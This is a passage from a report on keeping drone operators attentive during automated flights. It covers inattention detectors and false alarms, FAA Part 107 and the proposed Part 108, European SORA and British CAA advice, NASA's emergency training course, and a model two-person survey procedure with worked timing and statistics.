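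The two approaches can both be right, because a bored operator needs more to do and an exhausted one needs less. But the system has to distinguish boredom from exhaustion, since a mistake would give an exhausted operator more work or a bored one less. Both states tend to grow during a long, dull task, so a score calibrated on the start and end of such a task may not separate them.

Software also can't take over all of the operator's monitoring. It can track the battery while the operator rests, but it can't watch for a cable that the sensors can't detect. If the software detects that the operator is unfit while the drone is near such a cable, it would be safer for the drone to pause somewhere safe until another person takes over.

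Reducing workload makes more sense for an operator controlling several drones than for someone watching one drone on a quiet survey, who could be left with even less to hold their attention. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive ground control system of muliple-UAV operators in a simulated environment*, tested a control station that adapts to operators of several drones. Changes in the operators' pupils and gaze suggested a lower workload, and they liked the system.

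### Detecting inattention

A monitoring system has to infer attention from signals such as the eye movements described earlier or small variations in the time between heartbeats, which change with mental effort. Eye trackers and heart monitors are easier to use at work than scalp electrodes, but a surveyor outdoors may turn away from the eye tracker's camera, and a pulse can rise for reasons unrelated to the flight.

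Researchers also need examples of inattention to train these systems, but they can't keep asking operators whether they are paying attention without disturbing them. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2014), in *Hypovigilance Detection for UCAV Operators Based on a Hidden Markov Model*, built a detector for combat-drone operators that used brain signals. Instead of asking operators, they labelled signals from easy tasks as low vigilance and signals from difficult tasks as normal. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise easy work, which operators can also do attentively. It also needed separate training for each person.

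In the Army simulation, one type of brain activity was slightly higher when the soldiers had more to do, which contradicted earlier published work. A commercial system would need to perform well across many people and flights before an employer could rely on it, let alone use it to discipline someone.

### False alarms

Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms. The share of its alarms that are correct is

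*p* × *s* ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of checks at which the operator is inattentive, *s* is the share of those lapses the detector catches and *f* is the share of attentive moments at which it wrongly sounds. The table assumes one check a minute, with *s* at 80 per cent and *f* at 10 per cent.

| Operator inattentive at | Correct alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are correct |
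|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of checks | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| 20% of checks | 9.6 | 4.8 | 67% |
| 5% of checks | 2.4 | 5.7 | 30% |

The most attentive operators would therefore have the most reason to think the alarm was useless. In practice the detector might do worse. The eye-movement model described earlier predicted slow responses little better than guessing. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) note that earlier research on alerting systems had found that false alarms harmed people's use of automation more than missed events did.

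Ley and Carnaroli warn of alert fatigue, in which frequent warnings stop having any effect. They suggest holding back minor messages when the operator is busy and giving critical warnings a distinctive sound and appearance. A detector could begin with a gentle vibration and reserve the loud alarm for long lapses in attention. But *Cognitive Mechanisms in Drone Delivery Interaction Interfaces* reports a lack of systematic evidence on how pop-up design, training and task difficulty together affect where drone operators look.

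### Relying on the alert

People may also treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. Most of the Berlin students who had only been warned seem to have done this the first time an alarm failed to sound, and some of Williams's participants waited for a warning even after seeing their aircraft drift.

Alerts can still make operators safer even if they lead to more frequent lapses. If an alarm ends 80 per cent of lapses before they can do harm, operators would have to lapse five times as often to cancel the benefit. But when the drone is a few seconds from a cable, the alarm may end hardly any lapses in time, so even a small increase in lapses could make the operator less safe.

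Alerts that point to a specific danger may work better than ones that tell the operator to concentrate. In one simulator experiment, a single operator supervised several drones that could be damaged by crossing hazardous areas. A computer model used the operator's eye movements to predict failures and trigger cues, which halved the damage rate compared with no cues. This is unusually direct evidence from a drone task, because the experiment measured damage instead of workload or trust. However, the operator was overloaded and the hazards were already in the software's data, so the result may not apply to a bored operator or a cable the sensors have missed.

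### Evidence for each measure

Nearly all these measures are meant to reduce the same factor in the risk formula, the chance that an operator misses an event. Their effects therefore overlap, and an organisation can't simply add up the improvements reported for each one.

| Measure | Evidence from drone tasks | Evidence from elsewhere | Factor in the risk formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning people that automation fails | No direct test in these trials | Most students still missed their first fault without an alarm | Chance of a miss, probably by little |
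| Practice with simulated failures | No direct test in these trials | Large benefit within a day, but only for the kind of failure practised | Chance of a miss |
| Spoken checks at set points | None measured | Airline pilots' own accounts | Chance of a miss |
| Shorter watches and rotation | Soldiers' accuracy fell within half an hour; breaks not tested separately | Vigilance research shows a similar decline | Chance of a miss |
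| Fatigue management | One vendor's case study, without a comparison group | Not covered by these trials | Chance of a miss |
| Second observer | Accident reports suggest a benefit if the observer has a separate job | Automation bias also affects teams | Chance of a miss; harm from a miss, if the observer keeps people clear |
| Returning tasks to the operator | Some support in a simulator | Better monitoring in 1996; higher vigilance scores in air traffic controllers | Chance of a miss |
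| Moving tasks to software when the operator is tired | A 2025 design, without published figures in the trade account | Not covered by these trials | Rate of events needing intervention; chance of a miss |
| Alarms for inattention | Detection attempted with combat-drone operators; effect on missed faults unknown | Drivers respond to reminders but adapt to them | Chance of a miss |
| Cues that point to a danger | Halved damage in a simulator with several drones | Not covered by these trials | Chance of a miss |

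## What regulators and drone organisations require

Few of these measures are compulsory. A rule shows what a regulator expects, but people may ignore it, as Uber's test driver ignored the phone ban. Even when people follow a rule, it may not prevent accidents. Regulators also differ on how much a person should monitor the flight.

### Keeping the drone in sight under Part 107

Most commercial flights of small drones in the United States come under Part 107, a rule the FAA introduced in 2016. It makes one person, the remote pilot in command, directly responsible for the flight. That person may fly only one aircraft at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. The pilot must also keep the drone in sight, which *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) describes as unbroken visual contact.

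Part 107 requires the pilot to be able to see the drone throughout the flight without binoculars. Either the pilot or an observer must also keep checking where the drone is, what other aircraft are nearby and whether it endangers anyone. A pilot with an observer can study the controller while the observer watches the drone. Part 107 doesn't require an observer, so a pilot working alone has to do both jobs. A lone surveyor who spends a minute reading messages during an automated flight breaks the rule, but there may be nobody on the site to notice.

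To qualify for the FAA's certificate, pilots take a knowledge test on regulations and basic aviation, but no flight test. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's explanation that it manages the risk mainly through pilots' knowledge of the rules, and less through their skill or the reliability of a particular drone. This approach is suited to preventing mistakes caused by ignorance, such as flying in restricted airspace. It doesn't test whether a pilot can notice a rare fault or take manual control after one, so someone can hold the certificate without ever having flown a drone that can no longer determine its position.

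Tiredness gets little attention either. The FAA applies the general "fit for flight" standard from crewed aviation and has no mental or physical requirements specific to drones, according to Ley and Carnaroli's *How the World Is Addressing Human Factors in Drone Operations* (2026). The agency does fund research that could lead to such requirements. Its medical institute studies fatigue and attention in long remote flights, and the universities in ASSURE, which modelled one supervisor watching many drones, have since analysed drone traffic, compliance with the rules and collision risk. These later analyses may show where drones fly dangerously, but not whether their pilots were watching.

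### The Part 108 proposal

Flights beyond visual line of sight need a waiver from Part 107 or another special approval. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a separate rule, Part 108, to make these flights routine. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. On 8 December, the White House office that reviews regulations still had the final rule, which it had received on 10 July. The final rule could differ from the proposal.

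The proposal makes the drone organisation responsible for the flight and creates two jobs, which the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* and DroneXL describe. It doesn't use the word "pilot" for the people in charge.

| | Operations supervisor | Flight coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Answers for the safety and security of all the flights, and for staff training | Oversees the aircraft directly and intervenes if necessary |
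| When the organisation needs one | For almost every kind of flight except recreation | Only if the manufacturer's instructions call for one |
| Qualification | Training, experience or expertise, which the organisation judges | Five hours' experience with that model in the past 12 months, under supervision |
| FAA pilot certificate | None | None |

The FAA would list the topics that training must cover, and the drone organisation would decide whether its own staff were competent. Organisations flying larger fleets or heavier and faster aircraft would also need a formal training programme and a safety management system, which is a documented process for finding and reducing hazards.

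Five hours is enough to learn the screens, but a coordinator supervising one aircraft would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing a failure in that time, at the rough rate of one per 1,000 flight hours used earlier. The Berlin experiments suggest that the training's value would depend heavily on whether the organisation added simulated failures.

The proposal would also limit working time to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours' rest before each duty period and one day off a week. These limits protect sleep but still allow a coordinator to watch a quiet screen for hours, even though soldiers' accuracy in the Army simulation fell within the first half-hour. Uber's revised limits for its test drivers were much stricter.

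### How far Part 108 would rely on automation

Coordinators could change the aircraft's speed, height or heading with buttons, knobs or a touchscreen, but they would have no joystick, and the proposal would rule out designs that need someone to fly by hand. Pilot Institute, a drone school, says one coordinator could monitor several aircraft at once. The FAA would judge such plans case by case, according to its fact sheet. An aircraft could fly with nobody monitoring it if the manufacturer showed that it needed no coordinator and the FAA agreed.

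The FAA justifies this by pointing out that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention. Manufacturers would have to test their aircraft against agreed industry standards, and the aircraft would have to detect and avoid others that broadcast their position. In terms of the risk formula, the FAA mainly aims to make events that need intervention rarer, and accepts that a person may miss more of those that remain. As the earlier calculations showed, this could lower the overall risk if the software removes enough events and those that remain are no more dangerous.

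Drone companies broadly support routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Their trade association, AUVSI, pressed the government to publish the rule on the day of the deadline. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, AUVSI also supports letting certificate holders shape their own procedures and training under FAA oversight. A company that inspects power lines and one that delivers parcels need to practise different emergencies, so this freedom makes sense if the FAA checks the results.

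Many commenters still objected to the loss of manual control. *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises their argument that the ban would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground companies that rely on skilled pilots. Interviews by Grindley and colleagues give this argument some support, as three of the British pilots they spoke to dealt with failures before any warning appeared. But manual control helps only if the pilot has noticed the problem and can fly well under pressure, and the crew whose drone lost its position in 2019 tried to restart the automation instead of flying manually.

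Simpler controls could make responding easier, since a coordinator would press a button instead of recalling a rarely used skill, but they would also remove manual control as a last resort. If an aircraft lost track of its position, a command to change heading might not stop it from drifting, so it would need another way to navigate or land safely. The strength of the commenters' objection depends on how well manufacturers provide for such failures, which the FAA would have to judge from the manufacturers' tests.

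Daleo reports in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* that associations of private and airline pilots worry about how drone operations would keep a lookout for crewed aircraft, and fear greater risk to their members. Under Part 107, a person watches the sky near the drone and can spot an aeroplane that isn't broadcasting its position. Under the proposal, such an aeroplane would sometimes have to give way to the drone, except in places such as the approaches to airports. AOPA, the private pilots' association, wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast.

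This objection is stronger than the one about joysticks, because neither a coordinator watching a screen nor software that relies on broadcasts would detect an aeroplane that isn't broadcasting. The FAA reopened comments on these right-of-way and broadcasting provisions in January 2026. Ryan (2026) writes in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that a later report by the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

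The proposal drew 1,025,014 comments, according to the FAA's official record (2025). The total shows the level of interest but is not evidence about whether monitoring by a person would prevent accidents.

### Risk assessment in Europe

European regulators give the human crew more prominence but leave much of the detail to drone organisations. For flights above low risk, an organisation usually applies for permission with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), the method behind the Swiss aviation office's stopping-distance example. The organisation rates the danger to people on the ground and the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Together, these ratings place the flight on one of six levels. At higher levels, the organisation must give stronger proof that it meets a list of safety objectives.

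Some objectives cover the crew's training and competence, and another covers their fitness. The lowest fitness standard requires only a policy for how crew members declare themselves fit before a flight. Higher standards add limits on duty and rest, and then a system for managing fatigue. Other objectives deal with human error: the aircraft should protect itself against dangerous commands, the crew should be able to recover from mistakes, and the displays and controls should suit the people who use them.

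SORA addresses inattention better than a knowledge test does, because it treats the display and the aircraft as part of the problem. In June 2026, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, added the latest version, SORA 2.5, to its published collection of drone rules. But as Ley and Carnaroli point out, SORA is a way of assessing risk and sets no standard for human performance. National authorities and drone organisations largely decide what counts as fit. An organisation could produce complete training records without measuring how many faults its operators notice.

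Organisations can also misjudge their own risk. Before the Henley regatta accident, the organisation relied on a voltage check that the pilot later couldn't recall making. An assessor who counts a person's vigilance as a safeguard should have evidence of how often that vigilance fails.

### British advice on flying by hand

Britain has its own version of SORA, and its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) also promotes a checklist called IMSAFE, in which pilots ask themselves about illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue and eating. The checklist is free and takes a minute, but it relies on tired pilots to judge their own tiredness, often when a client is waiting.

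*You Have Control* (2023), a CAA safety article, advises pilots to practise bringing the drone back to its launch point by hand, as if they had lost assisted control. The CAA thinks this could particularly help people who often use highly automated modes for inspections and surveys. The advice is similar to Bainbridge's for industrial operators, but contrasts with Part 108, under which there would be no manual mode to practise.

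The advice helps pilots take manual control but does little to help them notice when they need to. It would help the crew who lost a drone in attitude mode, but not an operator who fails to see that the mode has changed. Practising over open ground also takes time and carries risk, and another British organisation gave up its manual mode after a crash near Lincoln. But practice is hard to replace for a drone that switches to manual control when positioning fails, because the pilot then has no choice but to fly it by hand.

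To limit distraction, the CAA also advises crews to cut unnecessary talk during take-off, landing and difficult manoeuvres, a practice that airline crews call a sterile cockpit. Crews should regularly call out the battery level or remaining flight time, take rest breaks, and feel able to veto a flight. The article describes a pilot whose drone hit a bridge after a technical failure. A less experienced colleague had seen odd compass readings on the previous flight but hadn't mentioned them at the handover, so changing operators helps only if the outgoing operator passes on what they have seen.

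The CAA notes in a guidance article that human error caused over 30 per cent of reported losses of control in 2021, more than any other factor. That category includes pushing the wrong button and attaching a propeller badly, so the share due to inattention is smaller and unknown. The article gives no data on whether pilots who follow the guidance have fewer accidents.

### NASA's course for remote pilots

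In 2023, NASA developed a course for flights beyond visual line of sight, which Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues describe in *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*. Until then, a safety pilot in the field had watched the drone and could take control, while a remote operator supervised the automated flight from a control room. The course prepared the remote operator to take charge without a safety pilot.

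NASA chose five trainees who already held two of its qualifications for controlling drones from the ground. To decide what to teach, researchers interviewed operators, observed them during missions and broke their job down into tasks. The trainees then had three four-hour simulator sessions, followed by live flights. The first session covered the software, flight planning and an ordinary simulated flight, and trainees who couldn't complete the preparations and the flight repeated it. The second covered normal routes, obstacles and landing sites, and the third consisted of nine emergencies in random order.

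| Emergency | What the trainee had to do |
|---|---|
| Satellite positioning fails | Track the drone by other means, then let it land or cut the motors |
| One control link fails | Switch to the backup and order the drone home after 15 seconds |
| A crewed aircraft appears without broadcasting its position | Descend to about 60 metres until it has gone |
| The same, but the drone can't continue | Have the software land at the nearest emergency site |
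| The software avoids an aircraft that is broadcasting | Judge whether the manoeuvre is enough, and step in if not |
| The software avoids an aircraft near the edge of the permitted area | Choose the safest course when the two limits conflict |
| A motor fails | Recognise it, then bring the drone back or end the flight |
| The battery drains unusually fast | Recognise it and land before the charge becomes critical |
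| Both control links fail, then another aircraft appears | Follow the drone on the airspace display and tell the crew where it is |

The silent aircraft is most like the hidden dangers discussed earlier. It appeared only on a separate airspace display, so a trainee who trusted the main screen would miss it. This resembles the Berlin training with missing alarms. The course also varied the failures, as the Berlin researchers recommended.

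NASA set limits before each flight so that nobody had to invent them in an emergency. The crew needed at least 4.8 kilometres' visibility and a steady wind of no more than 12 knots, with gusts up to 20. The drone also had to be able to land within two minutes, which kept it within about 670 metres of a landing site:

43 seconds' flying at 30 knots + 47 seconds' descent + 30 seconds' buffer = 120 seconds

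With this buffer, an inattentive pilot who notices a failure after 20 seconds can still land in time, but one who takes a minute can't unless the drone is nearer the site.

Trainees called out each phase of the flight and explained each step of a procedure and the reason for it. Those who had flown often and recently tended to rush and sometimes skipped steps, which looks much like complacency. Their explanations also showed that they misunderstood some of the systems. Trainees who lacked confidence responded late and said little to the crew. The instructors found that trainees forgot some of the material when two or three weeks passed between sessions, so an annual refresher looks too infrequent. NASA requires its remote pilots to keep their experience current every 90 days.

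All five trainees passed, and nobody had to repeat an emergency more than once. Each then flew three or four live flights in charge of the drone. However, the instructors used their own judgement to decide who passed, and they knew when each failure would occur. The trainees knew the session was about emergencies, so their situation was very different from supervising a fortieth uneventful flight. NASA recorded eye movements, workload and trust, but the paper does not report the results. Revesz and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and recommend testing people before and after the course, with a control group.

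A small company couldn't easily copy NASA's whole training arrangement. During live training, two people watched the radar and the air traffic, another was responsible for safety, and a fourth coordinated the flight. NASA also needed an engineer to run the simulator. The random emergencies and spoken explanations are easier to adopt, because an instructor can begin with a tablet and a list of faults.

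### A model procedure for an automated survey

The procedure below is for two people surveying a roof within sight of the drone. It combines official advice with evidence from earlier experiments and accidents. Its numbers are starting points that a drone organisation should adjust for its own aircraft and site.

| Item | Instruction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned watcher | The operator watches the controller. A named colleague watches the drone, sky and ground, and can order a stop. | Accident reports and custom; no trial with drone crews |
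| Phone ban | Personal phones stay in the vehicle. If a phone serves as the controller's screen, the operator turns off calls and messages. | Custom and common sense; Uber's crash shows that a ban needs checking |
| Scan interval | The watcher looks at the drone, sky and ground in turn, returning to each within 10 seconds. | Calculation; no trial of this interval |
| Callouts | At the end of each line, the operator states the charge, the wind and the next hazard. The watcher repeats any figure near its limit. | CAA advice and airline custom; effect on missed faults unmeasured |
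| Abort limits | Pause if anyone enters the area below. Fly home at a preset charge or wind speed. Land by hand if the drone loses its position. | The aircraft's known limits and accident reports |
| Relief time | Change operators when the drone lands for a new battery, or after 30 minutes if sooner. Report anything unusual at the handover. | Evidence that attention declines; the benefit of changing over is partly assumed |

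The longest safe gap between looks is

time the danger allows − time to understand, command and stop

Suppose the crew keep everyone 30 metres from the area under the drone. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second would reach that area in 20 seconds. If the watcher and operator need 5 seconds to react and stop the drone, the gap between checks can be at most 15 seconds, and a gap of 10 leaves some margin. A running child could cover the distance in about 6 seconds, so a busy site also needs a fence or someone guarding the entrance. For the hidden cable, the gap would be close to zero, so the crew should plan a route well away from it.

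Many operators have no colleague to watch or relieve them. Ley and Carnaroli cite NASA data in which 58 per cent of people who reported drone incidents worked alone, although people who report incidents may not be typical. A simpler rule for someone working alone would be to pause the drone in a clear place before answering a client, and to land before taking a break. This uses battery, but the operator doesn't have to divide their attention while the drone is moving.

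Abort limits are probably the most dependable part of this procedure, because the crew set them when they aren't under pressure. The crew still have to notice when the drone reaches a limit. Automatic alarms for the charge and wind limits would help, and would free the watcher to look for people and cables.

### Whether rules reduce accidents

The strongest evidence for a rule would be a comparison of accident rates before and after it took effect, or between organisations with different training. The CAA's 2021 figure is a share of reported events from one year, so it can't provide either comparison. NASA's course has no comparison group. ASSURE's literature review found very few papers that measured accidents.

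Accidents are also too rare for a single organisation to learn much from its own record. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change at the usual level of statistical significance, the flight hours needed in each period are roughly

7.84 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates per hour before and after the change. In the earlier invented example, training halved injuries from 10 to 5 per million flight hours. Detecting that would take about 4.7 million hours before the training and as many after it. Counting missed events, which fell from 200 to 100 per million hours, would take about 235,000 hours in each period, but nobody records events that operators miss without consequences.

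A drone organisation could learn more from simulated faults. If untrained operators miss 20 per cent of them and trained operators miss 10 per cent, about 200 faults in each group would be enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more if each operator faces several. Spreading the faults over long, quiet sessions would make the test more realistic but take more simulator time.

The proposed Part 108 could improve the accident data. It would require drone organisations to report each aircraft's flight hours, along with losses of control, unplanned landings and any damage above $500. They would also keep records of staff training and of who was assigned to each flight. Organisations would design much of their own training, so researchers with access to these records could compare accident rates between training programmes. The scattered records of British police drones don't allow this comparison.

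Such a comparison would have to allow for differences in aircraft, routes and weather, since a company that can afford a better course may also buy better drones. As with Uber's reforms, a simple comparison of accident rates before and after Part 108 would not show which change was responsible for any difference, because the rule would change the aircraft, the controls and the crew's duties at once.
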